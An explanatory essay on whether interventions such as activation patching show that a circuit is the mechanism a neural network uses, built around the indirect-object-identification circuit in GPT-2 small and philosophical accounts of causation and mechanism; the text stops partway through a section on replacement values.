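# Do interventions on a neural network show that a circuit is the mechanism it uses?

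## Circuits, interventions and the usual tests

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Anyone who has a network's file can read every weight and record every intermediate number, but even a small language model has over a hundred million weights, and none is labeled with its function. Researchers therefore borrow a method from biology. They change one internal part and infer what it does from how the output changes. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this with gene knockouts and brain stimulation. They relate it to a view of causation from the philosophy of science, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

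A successful series of such experiments usually produces a diagram of a few dozen parts joined by arrows, along with the claim that it shows how the network performs the task. Researchers disagree about when the experiments justify that claim, and much of the disagreement concerns how the experiments work. Most of the vocabulary and tests come from a handful of 2022–2024 papers on models that are tiny by current standards. Methods have changed since then, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the central example of that period as the standard case of tracing a circuit by hand.

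### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a prediction of the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and this vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Both work by addition: they read the current vector, compute something from it, and add the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, layer $\ell$ does this:

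$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

(The notation omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) Applying the equation layer by layer gives a final stream equal to the original token vector plus the output of every component. This makes transformers convenient to intervene on, because a head's contribution is one term in a sum and an experimenter can replace that term with another.

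Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one token's position to another's. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and every earlier one. The comparisons become weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors at those positions, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream at the query's position. When researchers write that a head "attends" from one word to another, they mean only that the weight between the two is large. MLPs work on one position at a time. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

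GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. In the model's computational graph, every head and every MLP is a node, and an edge connects two nodes wherever the output of one feeds into the input of a later one. The graph is dense because each node receives the sum of all earlier outputs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that someone proposes carries out a particular behaviour. Much recent work instead uses neurons or directions in activation space as nodes, but the classic example uses heads.

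### A circuit for picking the right name

That example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the sentence's indirect object. The team generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates and 100 first names. On 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time.

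An easy way to do the task is to list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 of its attention heads, which they sort into seven types.

| Head type | Heads | Attends from → to | Proposed function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token | 2 | each word → the word before it | copy information about the first "John" onto the next word |
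| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" → first "John" | mark that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" → the word after the first "John" | produce the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" → second "John" | lower the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" → earlier names, mostly "Mary" | copy the attended name to the output |
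| Negative name mover | 2 | as for name movers | push the attended name down |
| Backup name mover | 8 | varies | copy the name when the name movers are ablated |

At the second "John", the duplicate token and induction heads attend back to the first "John", or to the word just after it, and write the location of the first "John" into the residual stream. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads read this signal and write it into the queries of the name movers. The name movers then attend less to "John" and copy the remaining name, "Mary".

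The evidence for these labels is strongest for the name movers, which on average put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. Wang and colleagues also tested whether these heads copy whatever they attend to by passing individual names through each head's own matrices. The same name came out among the top five predictions in over 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head. The evidence is weaker for the duplicate token heads, and the team writes that it skipped some checks for lack of time. The circuit also contains no MLPs, although the model cannot do the task once all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated. The claim is about how attention heads route names while the MLPs keep running.

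### One intervention, step by step

The basic experiment, usually called activation patching, is to run the model several times and copy activations from one run into another. For example, one could patch head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), one of the name movers.

1. Run the model on the clean sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and save every activation.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally". No name now repeats, and Mary and John become about equally likely.
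3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but when the computation reaches head 9.9 at the final "to", overwrite the head's output with the one saved from the clean run. Everything later computes as usual.
4. Compare the new output with the outputs of the first two runs.

The usual measure for this comparison is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, here logit(Mary) − logit(John). GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on this task. For a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 would make Mary about 35 times as probable as John.

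Some made-up values show the arithmetic:

| Run | logit(Mary) | logit(John) | Logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 16.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted | 14.2 | 14.0 | 0.2 |
| Corrupted, with the head's clean output | 14.9 | 13.8 | 1.1 |
| Clean, with the head's corrupted output | 15.7 | 12.8 | 2.9 |

Copying one head's clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference from 0.2 to 1.1. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) defines the patching effect as this increase, 0.9. The logit differences of the clean and corrupted runs differ by 3.3, so the patch restores 27% of the gap (0.9/3.3). Copying the head's corrupted output into the clean run lowers the logit difference by 0.6, or 18% of the gap.

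The logit difference has two advantages over the probability of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component which raises every name equally cancels out of the difference, leaving only the choice between the two names. The logit difference also suits a network that works by addition. Adding 2 to the logit for "Mary" always adds 2 to the difference, but it can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. A known flaw is that a patch that damages the model tends to level all the logits, which looks like improvement if the model favoured the wrong name. Looking at the two logits separately is an easy way to check for this. In the table, the logit for "Mary" rose by 0.7 and the logit for "John" fell by 0.2, so most of the effect is on the correct name.

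The two directions of patching are different experiments, and it is easy to read one as the other. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") finds what is enough to restore a behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") finds what the behaviour cannot do without. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. Suppose component C switches on only if A and B are both on, and that all three are off in the corrupted run. Restoring A alone does nothing, and nor does restoring B alone, so the restoring experiment finds only C. Breaking either A or B in the clean run switches C off, so the breaking experiment finds all three. Now let C switch on if either A or B is on. Restoring A or B is enough to bring C back, while breaking just one of them has no effect, and this time it is the breaking experiment that misses them. (The backup heads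 in the table above are roughly an arrangement of this second kind.)

Restoring can also succeed when only part of the circuit is patched. Patching the name movers' clean outputs into the corrupted run should restore much of the preference for "Mary", even though the duplicate token heads are still in their corrupted state, because those outputs already reflect what the duplicate token heads computed in the clean run. A successful restoration therefore identifies a slice through the circuit, which may be much smaller than the whole circuit.

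Ordinary patching also changes everything downstream of the patched head, so it cannot show which later component the effect runs through. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which changes only what one head sends to one chosen receiver. They hold all the other heads at their clean values, swap the sender's output, and save the input that the receiver would now get. Then they run the clean sentence again with only that input replaced. They used this method to find the circuit, starting at the logits and working back through the layers. They first found the heads that directly affect the logits, the name movers, and then the heads that affect the name movers' queries, the S-inhibition heads.

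One of their results shows how much a well-chosen patch can reveal. The S-inhibition heads might steer attention away from "John" by carrying the name itself, or by carrying its position. The team built sentences in which one of these signals was right and the other random or reversed, and patched the four heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run. The starting logit difference was 3.55. With the position signal reversed and the name signal intact it fell to −0.99, and with both reversed to −3.16, so that the model now favoured John almost as strongly as it had favoured Mary. All six combinations lie close to

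$$2.31 \times \text{position} + 0.99 \times \text{name}$$

where each signal counts as 1 if right and −1 if reversed, and a random name counts as 0. The average error is 7% of the starting value. It is a fit of two parameters to six numbers, so some caution is in order, but it says a lot more than "these heads matter".

Ablation is the same operation, used to remove a component's contribution. The experimenter has to put something in its place. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average over some set of inputs, and resampling uses its value on a different input, as when head 9.9 received its corrupted output above. Wang and colleagues used means because zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. They took the averages over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names (Alice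 and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink). A name mover's average over those sentences still carries the information that some name comes next, but not which name. Averaging over the original sentences would have removed too little, because they all repeat a name and the average would have preserved that information. A circuit's scores depend on the choice of replacement, sometimes heavily.

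### Faithfulness, completeness, minimality

Patching heads one at a time identifies candidates for the circuit. To test a circuit as a whole, researchers ablate everything outside it. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for this test. Below, $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model, $F(C)$ is that of the model with only circuit $C$ intact, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with some set of components $K$ also ablated.

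A circuit is faithful if $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$. For the 26 heads, the gap is 0.46 and $F(M)$ is 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's score.

That percentage treats a logit difference of zero as the floor. Hanna and colleagues use the actual floor, which is what the model scores when everything is ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Here $m$ is the circuit's score, $b$ the full model's and $b'$ the fully ablated model's. With $m = 3.10$ and $b = 3.56$ as before, the result is 2.80/3.26, or 0.86, if the fully ablated model scores 0.30. If it scores 1.50, the result is 1.60/2.06, or 0.78. A result of 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than ablating everything, but results can fall outside that range. A circuit that omits heads which push against the right answer, like the negative name movers, can get a result above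 1.

Hanna and colleagues apply the test to edges. Each node $v$ then receives

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \left[\, i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u \,\right]$$

where $i_e$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ is in the circuit and 0 if not, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ its output in the corrupted run. With all edges in, this is the full model on the clean sentence. With none in, it is the full model on the corrupted one.

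Completeness is a harder test. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, $F(C \setminus K)$ should be close to $F(M \setminus K)$, meaning that the circuit and the model should perform similarly when the same components are removed from both. If a model has two identical sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which can do the task alone, then a proposed circuit containing only $C_1$ is perfectly faithful but leaves out $C_2$. The completeness test reveals this omission because ablating all of $C_1$ leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, while the model can still do the task using $C_2$.

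The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so the team tested only some of them. The gap was small for random subsets and for subsets made up of one whole head type. A greedy search, which built up $K$ one component at a time to widen the gap, found subsets with gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference (the match with the other 87% is a coincidence). The circuit is therefore not complete on the strictest version of the team's own test.

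They also scored a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, which omits the backup heads, the negative heads and a few weaker ones. It misses the full model's logit difference by only 0.1, less than the 26-head circuit does, so faithfulness alone would favor it. But it is the worse account, because removing random subsets of heads from both the circuit and the model was enough to produce large gaps between them.

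Minimality requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary components. For every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, meaning that ablating $v$ on top of $K$ has a large effect. The test includes $K$ because components can be redundant. In the model with two sub-circuits, removing one component of $C_1$ changes nothing while $C_2$ is intact, but makes the circuit fail when $C_2$ is ablated. All 26 heads passed, some with an effect of only about 1% of the full logit difference. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, note that some researchers now use "minimality" to mean that a circuit has as few components as high faithfulness allows.

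Researchers do not use the three tests equally often. They routinely test circuits for faithfulness, but testing for completeness takes a lot of computation. Hanna and colleagues wanted to show that their circuits were complete but did not see how to choose sensible sets to ablate.

### Automated search

Tracing the name circuit by hand took many patching runs. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated that stage with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and works back from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces the activation on the edge with the one from the corrupted run. It then measures how far the output has moved from the full model's, using KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). If the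 divergence grows by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, the algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had found all 68. But the results depended considerably on the corrupted sentences and the metric, and in one case on the order in which ACDC visited the edges.

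ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) needs only two forward passes and one backward pass in total. It estimates the effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ as $(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$, the change in the activation times the slope of the loss. If the loss is flat at the clean activation but steep a little further away, EAP gives an important edge a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. They used five points in their experiments. Researchers then build a circuit from high-scoring edges and compute its faithfulness.

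They aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% faithfulness, on six tasks. EAP-IG generally did as well as EAP or better. On verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored one essential edge, from the input to the first MLP, too low. On the indirect object task, though, both approximations stalled at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the metric was the logit difference, while circuits built from actual patching scores soon passed 0.8.

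By 2025 the field had begun to score these methods across many circuit sizes, because a single faithfulness figure depends on how many edges one allows. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) takes a series of circuits $C_k$, each containing a share $k$ of the edges, with faithfulness $f(C_k)$, and computes two integrals:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

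Circuits that scored 1.3 at every size would do better than a perfect copy of the model on CPR (1.3 against 1) and worse on CMD (0.3 against 0). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the components that make a model good at a task, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including the parts that hurt performance. Other researchers have recently looked for the circuit behind a single prompt, or swapped the MLPs for an approximation with more readable parts and traced the circuit there. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that it is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

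## What it means to say that a model uses a mechanism

When a circuit keeps 87% of a model's score, that is a result about outputs, but people conclude from it that GPT-2 small uses these heads to pick "Mary", which is a claim about how the model computes its answer. Several other claims fall between these two in strength, and researchers often switch between them because words like "represents" and "implements" fit them all. The table separates five claims, using the example of the S-inhibition heads, the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name.

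| Claim | Applied to the S-inhibition heads |
| --- | --- |
| The information is present in a component | One can tell from the heads' output where the first "John" stood |
| The component affects the output | Changing the heads' output changes the logit difference |
| The circuit can produce the behaviour alone | A circuit containing these heads still prefers "Mary" with everything else ablated |
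| The component has a particular role | The heads pass the position of the repeated name to the name movers, which then attend to it less |
| This organisation produces the behaviour in ordinary runs | When the intact model reads such a sentence, it arrives at "Mary" by this route |

Each of the first four can be true while the next one down is false.

To test whether information is present, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that reads a component's activations and predicts some property of the input. A successful probe is weak evidence of anything beyond the information's presence. Layers add to the residual stream, so what an early layer wrote there may still be readable much later, even if no component uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who found that models encode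 linguistic properties their training task does not require. Neuroscientists have the same problem. They can decode the category of a seen object from large parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from some layer, then refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it. An earlier layer could encode something else that affects both this layer and the refusal.

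A component can affect a model's output without being able to do the task by itself. For example, GPT-2 small cannot do the name task without its later MLPs, but MLPs alone cannot do it because they cannot move the name from early in the sentence to the final "to".

A circuit can perform a task on its own even if researchers have mislabelled what its parts do. For example, the faithfulness score of the 26 heads cannot show whether the S-inhibition heads send the name movers the word "John" or mostly its position. Determining that took a separate patching experiment. Automated search leaves even more to explain, because an algorithm like ACDC returns a list of edges without identifying their functions.

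The remaining gap, between the roles of the parts and the way they work together, is clearest in an experiment on mice that Hu and colleagues describe. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. One could say that each side holds the plan. That leaves open whether each side does so by itself, whether the two keep redundant copies, or whether each depends on the other. Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side, and its activity soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. The two sides therefore seem to be partly redundant and coupled, so that an intact side can restore the other. Silencing one side alone would not have shown this. (GPT-2 small has a similar trap. Someone who studied it only with the name movers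 ablated would correctly find that the backup name movers copy the name, and would be wrong to infer that the intact model mainly relies on them.)

### The same function by a different procedure

Quicksort and mergesort are two standard ways to sort a list. Quicksort picks one item, moves everything smaller to its left and everything larger to its right, then does the same within each side. Mergesort sorts each half of the list separately, then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Given 4, 3, 6, 1, 5, 2, both return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and they agree on every other list of numbers too, so you can't tell from the output alone which one was used.

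Interventions can. Suppose someone stops each program partway and changes the 2 to a 7:

| Program and stopping point | List at that point | After the change | Final output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quicksort, after the first split around 4 | (3, 1, 2) 4 (6, 5) | (3, 1, 7) 4 (6, 5) | 1, 3, 7, 4, 5, 6 |
| Mergesort, before the last merge | (3, 4, 6) (1, 2, 5) | (3, 4, 6) (1, 7, 5) | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 5 |

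Quicksort never compares the 7 with anything on the other side of the 4, so the 7 stays in third place. Mergesort compares it with the other half and puts it fifth. The procedures can give different outputs when someone changes an intermediate step, but the experimenter has to choose a change that distinguishes them. Turning the 6 into a 9 at the same two points gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 in both programs, so a researcher who tried only that would have mistaken the result for confirmation of whichever procedure they started with.

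*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines this distinction. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that, for the inputs in question, the intermediate value $s_i$ it assigns to each layer $i$ closely matches the model's actual activation $x_i$. A mergesort explanation of a quicksort program is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful. The definition is harder to apply to a language model, where $s_i$ might be "the repeated name is the fourth word" while $x_i$ is a long list of numbers, so someone has to supply a translation between them. How flexible this translation may be is a central dispute in causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a complicated network.

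A possible mechanism for a behaviour is any arrangement that would produce it, and the actual mechanism is the one that does. If a machine sorts a list with quicksort, mergesort is only a possible mechanism. Researchers can mistake a possible mechanism for the actual one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite two teams, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), that studied the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model. The proposed mechanisms contradict each other, so at most one can be actual, although both teams had the usual kind of evidence.

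Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, think researchers can get from a possible mechanism to the actual one the way biologists do, by combining several kinds of evidence and ruling out alternatives. Their example is a circuit for detecting curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah and colleagues analysed. The circuit spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. Olah's team synthesised the images that most strongly activate each neuron, sorted the neurons into families, and traced the weights back towards the input. Simple edge filters feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors. The neurons also responded to curves in natural photographs, but they might have been detecting only a few particular curved objects. So the team drew artificial curves and varied their fill and colour, and the neurons kept responding.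 One of the researchers then set the weights of a replica by hand, following the team's description, and its responses closely resembled the original's.

Kästner and Crook count the replica as a severe test, meaning one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed. That seems a little generous, because a working replica is in itself evidence only of a possible mechanism. A hand-written mergesort, for example, would reproduce the outputs of a quicksort program. In this case, the evidence that the network actually uses the replica's mechanism comes mostly from the team having read the replica's structure off the trained weights.

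### Causes and parts

The interventionist view of causation, on which changing a direct cause changes its effect while everything else stays fixed, is James Woodward's, from 2003. In the version that Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, quote, "everything else" means the other variables in a chosen set, and a change in the probability of the effect is enough. An intervention on X with respect to Y has to meet four conditions:

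- it causes X to take some value;
- it acts as a switch, so that X's usual causes no longer matter;
- it reaches Y only through X;
- it is statistically independent of anything that causes Y by another route.

Overwriting the output of head 9.9, one of the name movers, is about as close to this ideal as an experiment can get, and closer than biologists usually get. The new value replaces whatever the earlier layers would have produced, and it can affect the logits only through that head's output.

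But this also makes the result easy to obtain. Woodward's definition requires only that some intervention on the component change the output, and nearly every head in a transformer meets that requirement, because the experimenter can replace the head's output with a vector large enough to outweigh everything else. Most of the network therefore counts as a cause of most of what the model does, whereas a circuit is supposed to be a more selective set of components.

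Carl Craver's work in the philosophy of neuroscience is about which parts of a system belong to a mechanism. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich define a mechanism as a collection of entities whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for some phenomenon. Their main example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. Touch-sensitive neurons convert the touch into an electrical signal, networks of other neurons pass the signal on, and motor neurons drive the muscles. Most of the worm's other parts have nothing to do with backing away. A mechanism is always responsible for something the worm does, rather than for the worm as a whole, and a circuit is likewise always a circuit for a particular behaviour.

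In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver used mutual manipulability to decide which parts belong to a mechanism, in a passage quoted at length in Baumgartner and Casini (2025), *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if intervening on the part can change the behaviour and intervening on the behaviour can change the part. If neither works, the part does not belong. Craver's example is the rise in blood flow that brain scanners detect when someone performs a mental task. Starting the task raises the blood flow, but preventing the rise would not stop the person from performing the task, so the blood flow is not part of the mechanism. A variable that a probe can decode but no later component uses would fail the test in the same way.

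The problem lies in intervening on the behaviour as a whole. Baumgartner and Gebharter use the example of the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Potassium ions leave certain cells, pressure in the cells drops, and the tissue collapses. To intervene on the folding with respect to the potassium, an experimenter would have to change the folding in a way that could affect the potassium only through the folding. But the folding cannot change unless some of its parts change, and on the usual view a whole and its parts are not related as cause and effect. A touch must therefore affect the folding and the potassium by separate routes, which violates Woodward's third condition. The same argument applies to any behaviour and any of its parts, so mutual manipulability, taken literally, implies that no part ever belongs to a mechanism. In a language model, the obvious way to change the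 behaviour as a whole is to change the prompt, and that changes the components first.

Craver and two colleagues responded in 2021 by redefining the phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output. The experimenter now intervenes on the input, which is unproblematic. What makes something part of the mechanism, on this revised view, is that it lies causally between the two. They propose a set of experiments that together are enough to establish this. For head 9.9 they would be roughly these:

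- Give the model the prompt while ablating the head, and the preference for "Mary" shrinks.
- Activate the head without the prompt that normally activates it, by patching in its clean output, and a preference for "Mary" appears.
- Give the model the prompt and leave everything alone, and the head is active.
- Check that the activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as in the third, and that the ranges of values overlap.

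The matching condition in the last item is the most useful addition for interpretability because it excludes the oversized vector that made nearly every head count as a cause.

Passing these experiments is sufficient to show that a part belongs to the mechanism, but a part can belong without passing them. Craver and colleagues give the example of the kidneys, either of which can regulate the concentration of the blood. Removing one changes nothing because the other compensates, yet both are part of the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini object that the new criterion therefore never justifies leaving anything out. This matters for circuits because anyone who proposes a circuit of 26 heads also proposes to exclude the other 118.

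They also complain that constitution, the relation between a mechanism and its parts, has turned into ordinary causation. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that this has changed but does not object. She argues that the classic experiments on nerve impulses establish causal mediation, in which one thing affects another through a third, and that this requires no special relation between levels. This reading is probably adequate for neural networks, since people want to know whether the prompt affects the output through a given head in ordinary runs, and what that head contributes.

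### Relevance and role

Hu and colleagues give an example of how an intervention can show that a part matters while misleading people about what it does. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing a certain brain region disrupts the bird's song at once. Permanently destroying the region also disrupts the song, but the bird later recovers. A researcher who had done only the first experiment might well conclude that the region generates the song. Hu and colleagues, following Otchy and colleagues (2015), explain the difference by arguing that sudden silencing disturbs the circuits that normally receive the region's signals, so the effect does not isolate what the region itself does. The effects on singing fit this explanation, but they would also fit the possibility that other regions took over the work after the region was destroyed.

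Although a network's weights stay fixed, later components react to an ablation within the same run, so a measured effect always combines the loss of the component with the response of everything after it. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state the operation they think a component performs and derive predictions that would distinguish it from the alternatives. These should cover where and when an effect appears, which later quantities change and in what direction, and which stay the same. For example, if the S-inhibition heads work as proposed, corrupting their output should raise the name movers' attention to "John". A drop in the logit difference alone would be consistent with many other roles.

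Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a more specific test, due to Jacqueline Harding, for whether a pattern of activations represents some property Z of the input. The pattern has to carry information about Z, so that a probe can recover it. The model has to use that information, so that removing it hurts performance. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent the input, so that patching it in from an input that has Z makes the model more likely to treat an input without Z as if it had Z. The position signal in the name circuit does well on this last requirement, because reversing it was enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average. Damage to a component would more likely have evened out the model's preference between the two names than reversed it.

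### What published work reports

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers in the field habitually stop too early. They borrow the term "identification" from econometrics, where anyone who claims a causal effect is expected to name the assumptions under which the data determine that effect. They point out that a patching effect may run through a parallel pathway that is dormant in normal runs. Anyone who treats the size of the effect as proof of the proposed pathway is assuming that this has not happened.

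They examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders (a method for splitting activations into more readable features), causal abstraction and probing. One person coded all ten. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in passing. By their count, five papers offered a validation score, such as faithfulness, as causal support without saying what else would have to be true, and three did so in part. The other two, which distinguished validation scores from causal support, were both about how such methods fail.

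In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. Again, neither found a section on assumptions in any of them. Between 19 and 26 of the papers gave a score in place of an argument, depending on how the coders' disagreements are resolved. On the stricter count, this was least common in work on activation patching, where two of seven papers did it, compared with all six on sparse autoencoders.

Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand, and they say the sample cannot show how common the practice is. They regard zero out of 30 as their most robust finding, but it is very weak evidence about the papers' contents. The coders in the second audit saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether a paper has a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed only moderately on whether a paper substituted a score for an argument (Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and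 1 is perfect agreement), and poorly on whether it disclosed assumptions at all (0.26).

Some of the coding is debatable too. The paper on the name circuit gets a "no" for tests that could have falsified its claims, yet it reports a completeness test whose strictest form the circuit failed. It also reports backup heads, a parallel pathway of the kind Lin and Liu are worried about. The audit is fairly convincing about how researchers present their claims, but it is weaker evidence about how carefully they test them. The proposed remedy is modest. Researchers would say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what changes if the assumptions fail.

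### How much should "mechanism" mean?

One response, the deflationary view, is that this asks too much of the word "mechanism", which should mean only a useful causal model. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe a neuron firing as a single step in one explanation and as the opening and closing of ion channels in another, and neither description has a better claim to be the mechanism. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Sparse autoencoders split the same activations into more or fewer features depending on their settings, which is a defect only if there is a correct number of features. Joshi and colleagues discuss a more radical version, pragmatic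 interpretability, whose advocates work towards measurable goals and largely give up on using a model's internals to explain its behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, hold that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers may or may not manage to extract. But they accept that the right level of detail depends on what the explanation is for.

The deflationary view is right that the level of description depends on our purpose, but it does not follow that any useful model will do. Once someone has chosen a level, whether a program runs quicksort or mergesort no longer depends on purpose, as the example of the changed 7 shows. A model's usefulness also depends on what people have tried. Joshi and colleagues describe circuits whose ablation suppresses a behaviour on the test set but which prove brittle on different inputs. A deflationist who wants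 a model that holds up on different inputs, and that predicts what happens when someone alters an intermediate step, will need nearly all the evidence that a realist needs. Realists and deflationists would still disagree if two circuits passed every test anyone could devise. A realist would say that the evidence has not settled which circuit the network uses, while a deflationist would say that no question remains.

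### The inference, step by step

Suppose that interventions on a circuit change the output as predicted, and that the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. To conclude that the circuit is the mechanism the model uses, we need six more premises, each of which can hold to varying degrees. The argument is inductive because nobody can examine every rival explanation or every input.

1. **The replacement is fair.** The values that the experimenter writes into ablated components remove the information in question, and do not remove or add anything else that matters.
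2. **The states are realistic.** The interventions leave the network in internal states close to those that ordinary inputs produce.
3. **Nothing compensates or cancels.** Other components do not hide the effect of an ablation by making up for it, and the overall score is not the product of errors that happen to offset each other.
4. **No rival passes.** No substantially different circuit or algorithm does equally well on the same tests.
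5. **The internal steps match.** Each component carries the value that the hypothesis assigns to it at that step, and changing the value has the consequences the hypothesis predicts.
6. **Predictions hold on new and finer tasks.** The hypothesis correctly predicts behaviour on inputs that played no part in finding the circuit, and on questions more detailed than the original one.

Therefore, on inputs of this kind and at this level of description, the proposed organisation is what produces the behaviour in ordinary runs.

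## How the choice of replacement values changes the result

Wang and colleagues reported that 26 heads keep 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, but they measured those heads together with the average values that replaced the outputs of the other 118. The premise that the replacement is fair is, roughly, that the choice of those values did not matter much. If other reasonable values gave 40% or 150%, the 87% would be poor evidence about the heads.

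The replacement values can change the result because a kept component still takes its input from the rest of the network. A head in layer 9, for example, reads the residual stream, which is a sum of terms from earlier in the network. If an experimenter replaces most of those terms, the head computes different queries, keys and values, its attention may move to another word, and later heads receive the altered result. Layer normalisation also rescales the whole stream, so replacing one large term makes all the others larger or smaller, even if that term had nothing to do with the task.

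In a made-up example, a circuit's last component, K, outputs "Mary" if its input is above 5.5 and "John" otherwise. Its input is the sum of two numbers. One comes from inside the circuit and is 1 when Mary is the right answer and 0 when John is. The other comes from outside the circuit and is 5 on every prompt. The intact model is therefore always right, and Mary is the right answer on half the prompts.

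| What replaces the outside number | K's input | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its average (5) | 6 or 5 | 100% |
| Its value on another prompt (5) | 6 or 5 | 100% |
| Zero | 1 or 0 | 50%, because K always outputs "John" |

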